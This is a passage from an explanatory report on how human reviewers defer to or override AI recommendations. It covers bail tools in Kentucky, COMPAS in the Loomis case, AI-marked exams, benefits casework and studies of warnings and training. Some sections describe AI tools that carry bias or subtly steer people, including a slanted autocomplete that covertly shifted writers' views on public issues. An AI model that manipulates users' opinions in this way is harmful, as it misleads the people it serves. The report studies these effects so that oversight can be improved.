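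*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) connects this to a wider loss of skill, arguing that a tool can improve people's results while they use it but weaken their ability to do the task alone. The Anthropic experiment is a milder example of lasting influence. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the specialists to justify their choices after the task, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

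None of this shows how long the effect would last in a recruiter who used a biased tool for a year. But after an employer withdraws such a tool, recruiters' next decisions may carry the same bias, and a supplier who trains a replacement on those decisions could build it in again. An employer who wants to know how recruiters judge without AI should therefore measure this before introducing the tool.

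### Why reviewers defer

The wish to save effort has the strongest experimental support as a reason people follow wrong recommendations. In the experiments on screens, people corrected an AI less often when they had to type a replacement, and relied less on wrong answers when an explanation was quick to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that competing tasks add to the problem.

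Trust also matters, but less than one might expect. Participants in Pearson and colleagues' experiment followed human hints about as often as AI hints, and the volunteers who saw labelled pairs of faces also treated the two sources alike. Much deference to AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to follow advice. Wilson's participants could be influenced even by recommendations they thought were poor, so telling reviewers to trust the tool less may not be enough.

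The pathology experiment suggests that time pressure makes people rely more on the AI, but earlier results conflict, and Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on automation less when time was short. More experienced specialists gave the AI's estimates less weight, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided answers. This protects them from wrong advice but may also make them miss good advice.

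Diffused responsibility is a plausible explanation but has less direct evidence. A recruiter may assume that the supplier has tested the tool for bias, while the supplier assumes that recruiters will catch its mistakes. In the car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues, people who held the AI more responsible for the result tended to abandon more right answers, but this was only a correlation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that people must be able to tell which decisions are theirs to make, however confidently an AI offers to make them. Recruiters can't work out which decisions are theirs from a job description that contains only the instruction "review the AI's output".

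### When following the AI is reasonable

A reviewer who follows a more accurate system will often make better decisions. If a tool is right 90% of the time and a caseworker is right 75% of the time, and the caseworker cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, the caseworker will be right more often by accepting all of them. The benefit of using AI can be large. In the Anthropic experiment, serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65.

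The case for accepting weakens when a wrong acceptance does more harm than a wrong rejection. Let *q* be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, *A* the harm of accepting a wrong one and *R* the harm of rejecting a right one. Rejecting does less harm on average when

*q* × *A* > (1 − *q*) × *R*, or *q* > *R* / (*A* + *R*)

If wrongly suspending a family's payments does as much harm as wrongly continuing them, the caseworker should reject a recommendation only when it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly suspending them does nine times as much harm, the caseworker should reject a recommendation to suspend when the chance that it is wrong is above 10%. A caseworker who knows only that the tool is right 90% of the time would then have no reason to prefer suspension. Opening the sister's letter takes a minute or two, so it is worth doing even when the chance of error is much lower.

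Reliance is reasonable when it is calibrated, meaning that the reviewer's trust matches the tool's reliability in the situation at hand. Even a calibrated reviewer will accept some wrong outputs, and each counts as over-reliance in the sense used here. The reviewer is at fault when the file contains a reason for doubt and they ignore it or never look. By this standard, it was not irrational in itself for the pathologists to move about halfway towards the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving independent advice a weight of 50% is generally reasonable, and that people usually give other people's advice only about 30%. The problem was that the pathologists also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though by less.

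To check whether reviewers' reliance on AI is calibrated, an office has to count the correct advice they reject as well as the wrong advice they accept. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* makes this point about tests of people who work with AI. A test made up only of AI errors would give full marks to someone who rejected everything.

Average accuracy also doesn't measure whether a tool treats groups equally, and a careful reviewer may be unable to tell. In Wilson's experiment, an AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose both white candidates one time in six, so a recruiter filling one vacancy would have little reason to suspect bias. The chance of this happening for ten vacancies in a row is about one in 60 million. Someone at the company has to compare the recommendations across vacancies to detect such a pattern.

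## When reviewers override the AI selectively

Encouraging reviewers to override an AI more often would reduce deference, but not necessarily bias. Suppose a bail tool assesses two groups of 100 defendants and recommends releasing 60 from each. The table shows the results for three judges who sometimes overrule a recommendation to release but never a recommendation to detain.

| Judge | Overrides in group A | Overrides in group B | Released in group A | Released in group B |
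|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Overrides selectively | 5 | 15 | 55 | 45 |
| Overrides often but evenly | 15 | 15 | 45 | 45 |

The selective judge creates a 10-point gap in release rates with 20 overrides, while the even-handed judge makes 30 and creates no gap. An auditor could miss the selective judge's gap because the tool treats the groups identically and the ratio of the judge's release rates is 45/55 ≈ 0.82, which would pass the four-fifths test from US hiring guidelines. The override rates show the disparity more clearly, since the judge rejected 25% of release recommendations in group B and only 8% in group A.

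Some reviewers override a tool because of algorithm aversion, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes as preferring human judgment even when the evidence clearly favours the algorithm. But a judge who distrusts all software might override often but evenly across cases, so selective overriding needs another explanation.

Prejudice is not always the explanation. The judge might have known that ten more people in group B were planning to leave the state. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* defines discrimination as a difference in a judge's release rates between white and Black people with identical potential for misconduct, such as missing court or being arrested again. Two defendants with the same risk score can differ in ways that the tool does not measure, so a difference in how a judge treats them is a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination.

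### Advice that fits a stereotype

Researchers in the Netherlands tested for selective adherence, the habit of following advice that fits one's stereotypes. They showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias. When they then varied the teacher's ethnic background, people tended to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the advice made no significant difference.

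When the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They ran this version soon after a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the public than about officials.

In an American experiment on pretrial risk assessment, the defendant's race affected how participants followed and overrode the tool. When the defendant was Black, the tool's advice was 25.9% more effective at raising participants' risk estimates, and participants were 36.4% more likely to choose a higher risk than the tool had predicted. These are relative differences, so they do not show how many defendants would be affected. The participants were also not judges. More confident participants tended to perform worse, so a reviewer's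 confidence is a poor reason to trust an override.

Reviewers can also create a disparity even when every override is correct. Suppose the benefits tool recommends suspending payments to 100 claimants in each of two groups, and is wrong about 10 in each. A caseworker finds the recommendations for group A surprising and opens 80 of those files, but opens only 20 for group B. If the errors are evenly spread and the caseworker recognises every one in the opened files, they will correct eight errors in group A and two in group B. Eight people in group B will then wrongly lose their payments, compared with two in group A.

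### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The most detailed evidence from real decisions comes from Kentucky. Judges there can set money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a 2018 case in which a judge set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

From March 2011, Kentucky's tool used 12 yes-or-no questions to score each defendant from 0 to 24 points. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points. Scores up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 or more high risk. Judges heard only the risk level. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that they set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones.

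Because the tool calculated risk in the same way before and after the law, Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could study the effect of adding a recommendation. Let *L* be the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who received no money bail, and *H* the share of high-risk defendants who received none. The estimated effect is

(*L* after − *L* before) − (*H* after − *H* before)

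Subtracting the change among high-risk defendants removes anything that affected all cases equally, such as a general move towards leniency.

By this method, the recommendation raised the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4. The two groups' rates had been similar before the law. If judges had always followed the tool afterwards, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so judges' departures from the recommendations account for about two-thirds of it.

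A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. This is true of the state as a whole, but Albright found that most of the gap came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating the two groups differently. Judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When the analysis allowed each judge to respond differently, the racial difference shrank by 75% and could have been due to chance. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the law, had reached a similar conclusion in 2018.

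The invented example below shows how this can happen. Each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, and the tool recommends no money bail in every case.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Follows the recommendation | White defendants without money bail | Black defendants without money bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural judge | 900 | 100 | 60% | 540 | 60 |
| City judge | 400 | 600 | 30% | 120 | 180 |
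| Total | 1,300 | 700 | – | 660 (51%) | 240 (34%) |

Training either judge to treat the races equally would not close the 17-point gap, because both already do. A Black defendant who stays in jail is harmed as much as if the judge had treated the races differently, but to close the gap, the courts would have to address why the city judge rejects so many more recommendations.

Fear of blame is one possible reason. McKay explains that people can see a bail judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have returned to court. A recommendation lets a judge share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. Albright suggests that Kentucky's elected judges may have felt that a recommendation protected them less in more racially mixed counties. But judges' responses were no longer significantly linked to the share of Black defendants once Albright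 accounted for whether the county was rural, so something else about cities may explain the link.

The blame theory is better supported as an explanation of why the recommendation had any effect. A revised version of the paper, Albright (2025), *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, focuses on this question. Even allowing for judges having probably ignored the risk levels in about 20% of cases before the law, it finds that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a tool to recognise those defendants as low-risk, which suggests that the recommendation changed more than their predictions of risk.

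Risk scores can also contribute to unequal treatment in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, 2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. According to the Montreal summary, Virginia judges who used such a tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

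### Harsh marks from an AI

Reviewers can also be selective about which kind of mistake they correct. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on a pupil's exercise. Each teacher saw one version of the exercise, with its five answers already labelled correct or incorrect. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI.

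They measured what they called the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1. Despite its name, the measure does not compare groups of pupils.

| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Average gap when the mark came from a "colleague" | Average gap when it came from an "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
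| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought an AI had given them. The AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. For lenient marks, the difference between the labels could have been due to chance.

The label therefore mattered only when the mistake hurt the pupil. If an AI marked one group of pupils too harshly, teachers might restore fewer of that group's lost points than if a colleague had made the same mistakes. The experiment did not test this, because it did not vary the pupils' backgrounds. It also made the fair mark unusually easy to work out. In ordinary marking, teachers might rely on the AI more because they are unsure, or look more closely because nobody has labelled the answers.

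The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but was not statistically significant among older, less educated or less confident teachers. Because the estimates for some of these groups overlap, the results don't justify choosing reviewers by these traits. But they give schools little reason to assume that teachers who are good with computers will be better at checking an AI.

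Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect on harsh marks to teachers' belief that the AI was competent and responsible. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so the choice may have influenced the ratings.

### When overrides correct the tool

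Evidence from child-welfare screening supports human discretion. Staff answer calls about possible abuse or neglect, see a risk score for the family and decide whether to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied a period when a tool displayed some incorrect scores. Staff noticed errors at least some of the time. They were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval.

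Overrides can also reduce racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues found that child-welfare workers' decisions produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than following the tool alone would have.

Counting overrides could make such workers look prejudiced. Suppose 50 of 100 families in each of two groups need an investigation. The tool correctly recommends 50 investigations in group A but 70 in group B. A worker who cancels 15 of the unnecessary ones in group B, and none in group A, cuts the gap in investigation rates from 20 points to 5. Yet their override rate is zero in group A and 21% in group B, a bigger difference than that of the selective judge at the start of this section.

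A smaller gap is not always an improvement. If 70 families in group B needed an investigation, cancelling 15 of those investigations would leave children at risk. An override should be judged on whether it was right about that family as well as on its effect on the totals.

### Why some overrides help

The child-welfare workers may have done well because they had information the tool lacked. A worker who takes the call can ask how the caller knows and whether the child is safe now, while the tool may have only official records. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges heard the risk level during a phone call that was sometimes short.

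The main argument for letting people override a tool is that they may know things it doesn't. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a dilemma for officials such as judges and social workers. They must treat everyone equally by following rules but also respond to individual circumstances, and these duties conflict. Some of the Greek teachers thought an AI could not respond to circumstances. One asked whether it would know that a pupil had been ill, or had missed lessons because a teacher was absent. Illness is a good reason to reconsider a mark, but a teacher who asks about it only when a favourite pupil does badly is being unfair.

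Feedback helps only if it covers both kinds of mistake. A bail judge who jails 15 people against the tool's advice will never see any of them miss a court date, so all 15 decisions can seem right. Researchers can learn more by comparing judges. In a large mid-Atlantic US city, they found that judges often overrode the tool for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. Among judges who released the same share of defendants, the rate of misconduct by those released differed noticeably, so some judges were better than others at deciding whom to release.

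Incentives can improve or distort overrides. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which making people socially accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias, and suggests that this matters for elected judges. The drawback, seen in Kentucky, is that accountability can make judges override recommendations of leniency if the public blames them only for releasing the wrong people. Reviewers also need to be accountable for unnecessary harshness.

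Recording reasons might also help. A supervisor who must approve an override can ask what information the worker has that the tool lacks. However, none of these studies isolated the effect of written reasons, and a prejudiced reviewer can invent an acceptable one. Green argues that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An office that already uses one can start collecting that evidence by keeping a good record of its decisions.

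### What a manager should log

The manager of the benefits office should keep a record for every recommendation, including those that caseworkers accept. A log of overrides alone would not show that the caseworker opened 80 files in one group and 20 in the other.

| Entry | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The tool's recommendation and the final decision | Whether overrides help one group and harm another |
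| The documents that the caseworker opened before deciding | Whether some groups get more careful checks |
| The fact behind the decision and where it appears in the file | Whether the reason is true, and whether it applied equally to other claimants |
| Whether the tool had that fact | Whether the caseworker added information or weighed the same evidence differently |
| The caseworker and the office | Whether a gap comes from individual caseworkers or from differences between them |
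| The result of any appeal or later investigation | Whether the decision was right |

The manager also needs to know which group each claimant belongs to, but should keep this information off the caseworker's screen. The claimant's name or address may still reveal it.

The recorded reasons become useful when the manager looks for the same fact in other files. Suppose the tool recommends continuing payments to 40 claimants in each group who have irregular cash deposits. Caseworkers override it and suspend 12 claimants in group B but only 3 in group A, giving "irregular deposits" as the reason each time. The reason is true in all 15 cases, but caseworkers suspended 30% of such claimants in group B and 7.5% in group A. They may know something else about these claimants, so the manager should ask. If they cannot say what it is, prejudice becomes a more likely explanation.

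Appeals are an incomplete record of mistakes because some people never appeal. The manager could have a second caseworker review a random sample of both accepted and overridden recommendations without knowing the first decision.

Useful overrides can also improve the tool. If caseworkers keep cancelling suspensions because the deposits were repayments of family loans, the supplier can change how the tool treats such deposits. Claimants would then depend less on whether a caseworker happens to open the right letter.

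## Advising people not to defer: warnings, disclaimers and training

The easiest way to get a caseworker to open the right letter is to warn them that the tool can be wrong. A supplier can add a warning to the screen in an afternoon, and the office can later point out that it warned its staff. The warning's effect depends partly on how much information it gives.

| Kind of advice | Example | What the caseworker learns |
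|---|---|---|
| General notice | "AI can make mistakes" | Some recommendations are wrong |
| Stated error rate | "10% of recommendations are wrong" | How many are wrong |
| Instruction | "Do not suspend payments on the recommendation alone" | The decision needs other evidence |
| Practice on errors | Past claims that the tool got right or wrong, with the answers afterwards | What a mistake looks like |

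Telling people not to defer to an AI is similar to the police rule that a facial recognition match is only a lead. That rule did not prevent the arrests of Robert Dillon and Porcha Woodruff. Training with practice cases takes the most time, because someone has to prepare the cases and caseworkers have to stop work to go through them.

### Warnings in a make-believe clinic

A 2023 study by Vicente and Matute found that people kept an AI's bias after they stopped using the AI. Their 2026 paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested whether warnings, in the form of general notices and stated error rates, would prevent this.

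Participants played clinicians who had to detect an invented disease. Each tissue picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. After some practice, participants classified 60 samples, each with an AI's recommendation above it. The AI was wrong about 10 of them, all with the same mix of colours. In the first experiment, for instance, it misclassified every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The researchers then switched the AI off, and participants classified 25 more samples.

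Of the 175 students in the first experiment, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest saw no figure. The second and third experiments recruited 198 and 243 people online. Some of them read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". Another group in the third experiment read the warning but had no help from an AI. The table shows how often people misclassified samples with the mix of colours that the AI got wrong.

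| Experiment | Message | People | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | About 17% | About 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 98 | About 30% | About 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 78 | 4% | 6% |

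In the first experiment, the message had a statistically significant but modest effect. Partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, was 0.043; by convention, 0.01 is a small effect and 0.06 a medium one. The only clear difference between groups was that people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people given no figure. This difference appeared only in the second half of the AI's mistakes, after the group given no figure had begun to follow the AI more.

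Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy rate. The averages favour this, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could be due to chance. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which they cite, found that either figure made people less willing to accept an AI's advice and that the wording made no difference. Stating the error rate takes no extra effort, so an office might as well do it, but there is stronger evidence for giving a figure than for choosing one wording over the other.

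The figures led people to follow the AI's mistakes less often, but not by giving them a more accurate picture of the AI. Its true error rate was 16.7%. Afterwards, people who had seen no figure guessed 22.3% on average, compared with 27.3% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group.

The general warning appeared to cut errors by almost half in the second experiment (partial eta squared 0.039). The third experiment tested the same warning again, and the difference while the AI was on shrank to three points, which could be chance. Pooling the two experiments gives an error rate of 24% with the warning and 32% without it. In the third experiment, people who had both the warning and the AI made eight times as many errors as people who had no AI, which explains most of the large group effect (0.145).

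The warning may have helped more after the AI was turned off. In the third experiment, warned people no longer made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while unwarned people still did. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from inheriting the AI's bias. But the difference between warned and unwarned people (15% against 24%) was not significant either, so the second experiment supports this conclusion better.

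Some of the final samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. In the second experiment, warned people classified 59% of these samples in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 66% for unwarned people, a difference that could be due to chance. A warning can prompt people to look again, but looking again at an evenly split sample doesn't settle how to classify it. The same may be true of claims on the borderline of a benefit rule.

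The task was also unusually favourable to warnings. People classified almost every sample correctly without the AI, so anyone who doubted a recommendation could check it at a glance, whereas a caseworker would have to read a file. Easy checking is probably also why the warnings in the first experiment did not make people reject correct advice. The online sessions lasted only about 14 minutes, so the experiments cannot show whether a warning still works after a caseworker has seen it many times.

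### Warnings about a slanted writing assistant

A second set of experiments gives a more discouraging result. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes research led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and published in *Science Advances*. Across the experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues, some with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had programmed its suggestions to favour one side.

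In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who wrote with the AI ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. About 30% of those with the AI accepted none of its words, but their views shifted too. Reading the AI's arguments as a list shifted views less than writing with it.

The second experiment tested the warnings. The researchers measured 1,097 people's views on topics such as fracking and the death penalty, and weeks later had them write about one of the topics. Before the writing task, the researchers told some people that the AI was biased. They told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in people's views.

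Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that researchers tested a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." About three-quarters of the participants who were given the AI considered its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The two sets of experiments may differ because warned people in the clinic could compare a wrong label with the sample underneath it. A writer who sees the suggestion that the death penalty violates the US Constitution cannot check it in a similar way, because it is an argument rather than a wrong answer. Williams-Ceci's experiments did not identify how the shift happens. People may, for example, infer their opinions from what they have just written.

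In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (2026), the neuroscience writer Tim Requarth argues that noticing a wrong suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's whole view of a problem has changed. He describes a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass in which a computer praised people for how they played a guessing game. Those who knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance still rated themselves higher than people who received neutral feedback.

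Telling a caseworker to look for mistakes in a benefits tool's summary will not help if the summary is accurate but misleading. Suppose the tool writes, "The claimant received three large cash deposits and did not mention them at her interview." Both facts could be true even if her sister was repaying a loan and nobody asked about deposits.

### The written caution in the Loomis case

The best-known legal attempt to control an AI tool with a warning came from Wisconsin. In 2013, prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from an interview and a criminal record. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision,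 citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores.

Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the secret scoring method and that the scores described groups rather than him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

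Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also list these limits and should include five cautions. The cautions are all relevant, but each raises a question that the judge cannot answer from the report.

| Caution | What the judge still does not know |
|---|---|
| The company keeps its method secret | Whether the score gives too much weight to something in this defendant's past |
| Scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals | Whether this defendant is typical of the group |
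| Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk | How much to discount a minority defendant's score |
| The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has checked it on Wisconsin's population | Whether scores in Wisconsin are too high or too low |
| The tool was designed for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | How well it serves the permitted uses at sentencing |

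*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, called the warnings important but probably ineffective. Its main objection was that they do not show how strong the criticisms of COMPAS are. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, although its maker disputed the analysis. A judge who reads only that studies "have raised questions" cannot tell whether to treat a high score as slightly too high or as worthless.

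The comment also doubted that judges could make the adjustment even with better information, because the method is secret and few judges understand such tools. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, admitted that her own court also lacked this understanding. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet they refused to let its maker submit a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, so they would have had to do more than read the cautions.

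Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. A judge may not be able to tell which of the two they have done. The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen the five cautions, and said later that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the scores. The Supreme Court accepted this. Green objects that the court eased its worries about risk scores by pointing to judges' discretion, without reducing the harm the scores can do.

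Nobody can rerun the sentencing to check whether the judge was right, but sincere denials are generally weak evidence. Requarth describes an experiment in which estate agents valued a house after seeing an asking price that the researchers had altered. The price anchored the agents as heavily as it anchored students, but the agents largely denied its influence, while the students admitted it.

### Testing the court's caution

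*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants considered 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made no real difference, and neither did telling people that the predictions were not very accurate.

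A warning can change people's estimates without changing their decisions. Suppose someone refuses bail whenever they put the risk above 50%, and the warning lowers each of their estimates by five points. Their decision will change only for defendants they would otherwise have put between 50% and 55%. They will still refuse bail to a defendant whose risk they now put at 65% instead of 70%.

Stronger measures did change decisions, but for the worse. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača combined striking graphics with feedback and payment for correct answers, people followed the advice less often and were more likely to reject it when it was closer to the truth.

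Another experiment tested only the caution about minority offenders. In it, 225 online workers predicted whether 40 real defendants from Florida would reoffend. They were right 54.2% of the time without COMPAS scores, 51.0% with the scores, and 53.5% with the scores and the caution. These differences could all be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the caution.

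The scores still influenced people. In a follow-up, the researchers showed one group scores that had been lowered by three points and another group scores that had been raised by three points. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average and the second at 5.96. A tool can therefore anchor people's judgments without making them more accurate.

None of these participants were judges, and the experiments concerned bail and predictions of reoffending, not sentencing. Judges have more experience, and lawyers on both sides can argue about a score. *Judging Risk*, which studied how judges use risk assessments at sentencing, found that their use varied widely and their attitudes were divided. The same warning may therefore reach judges who already ignore the scores as well as those who give them too much weight, though ideally it would affect only the latter.

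### Why a warning can fail

A general warning does not show which recommendations are wrong. Suppose the benefits tool recommends 100 suspensions and is wrong about 10. A caseworker who heeds the warning but has no time to read the files might reject 20 of them on instinct. If that instinct is no better than chance, the 20 would include two wrong recommendations and 18 right ones, and the number of correct decisions would fall from 90 to 74.

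The warning, like the labels in the face-matching experiment, has changed *c*, the caseworker's standard of proof, but not *d′*, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Such a change reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. This can be worthwhile if wrongly suspending payments does much more harm than wrongly continuing them, but the office could do this more consistently by having the tool recommend fewer suspensions.

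A warning may also make people distrust a tool that deserves their trust. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read a warning about bias were less likely to trust a fair model. A supplier that puts a warning on every product, good or bad, will make the good ones less useful.

A notice also gives caseworkers no extra time. If the office does not allow them enough time to read the file, the notice mainly protects the office, which can blame the caseworker for any mistake.

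Repetition probably weakens a warning too. The same line appears beside right and wrong recommendations, so a caseworker who checks will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten. People may stop paying attention, as with the false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley described. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings may have to appear beside the biased suggestion, at the moment it influences the user. Such a warning would be harder to forget, but someone would first have to know which suggestions are biased.

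Advice seems to work better when it gives people a specific task, such as imagining the opposite search term in Leung and Urminsky's experiment.

### Training and accountability

Training could improve *d′* as well as *c*, because it can show people what the tool's mistakes look like. But training takes very different forms, and some may not help.

Requarth describes a 2025 study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their results but judged them less accurately. The study compared people who already had different levels of knowledge, so it does not show that a course on AI would make anyone a worse judge. Still, managers can't assume that the employee who knows the most about AI will be the best at reviewing its output.

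Skill at the task is not enough to prevent deference either. Vicente and Matute's participants practised with feedback and had to classify at least five of six samples correctly before they could continue. Those who then worked alone made almost no errors. But in the third experiment, participants who had the same practice and then used the AI without a warning accepted about a third of its mistakes. Requarth reports that the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

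Letting people see the AI fail is more promising. Vicente and Matute cite two experiments in which people who saw an AI fail early on became less inclined to follow it. In one of them, by Vered and colleagues, people had also read that the AI could be wrong and that they could contradict it, but they still followed its wrong advice. In their own experiments, Vicente and Matute kept wrong recommendations out of the first ten samples so that an early failure would not distort the results. However, people who see a tool fail may then avoid it even when it performs better than they do.

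A benefits office could reduce this risk by including cases the tool got right when it trains caseworkers. They would decide past claims with the tool's recommendations in front of them, and learn after each claim whether the recommendation was right and what in the file showed this. If half of the practice recommendations are wrong but only one in ten real ones is, caseworkers may expect half of the real ones to be wrong too. The trainer can include extra mistakes for practice, but should tell caseworkers how common mistakes are in real work.

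Feedback alone may not be enough. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's study, feedback and payment for correct answers had only a small effect on participants' decisions, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. The participants were predicting whether people would reoffend, which may depend on events that no file records. Feedback should teach caseworkers more, because a caseworker who learns that a deposit was a loan repayment can look for the same kind of letter in the next file.

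Accountability reduced automation bias in the research that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites, but it too helps only if the person can improve the decision. The online workers who judged the Florida defendants could triple their pay by getting more than 65% of their predictions right, but their average accuracy was well below that.

Accountability can also encourage deference. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may follow an AI against their own judgment because they expect blame if they contradict it and turn out to be wrong. If an office investigates caseworkers only after an override goes badly, accepting every recommendation is the safest way for them to keep their jobs. Caseworkers should also have to justify accepting recommendations that turn out to be wrong.

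### Two notices for a benefits officer

A typical notice on the benefits tool might read:

> AI produced this recommendation and can make mistakes. Use your professional judgement and do not rely on the recommendation alone.

The notice is accurate, but it would apply to any AI tool in any office. It gives the caseworker no information about this claim and no more time to examine it.

To write a better one, the office needs to know where the tool goes wrong. Suppose a review of past decisions shows that 20 of every 100 recommended suspensions rest on cash deposits, and that six of those 20 are wrong. Among the other 80, only four are wrong. The office could then put this notice on the 20 and leave the others without one:

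> This recommendation to suspend is based on cash deposits. In the past year, 3 in 10 recommendations like this were wrong, usually because the money was a loan or a repayment. Before you decide, open the deposit records and the claimant's letters. You have ten extra minutes for this claim. If the file does not explain the deposits, ask the claimant.

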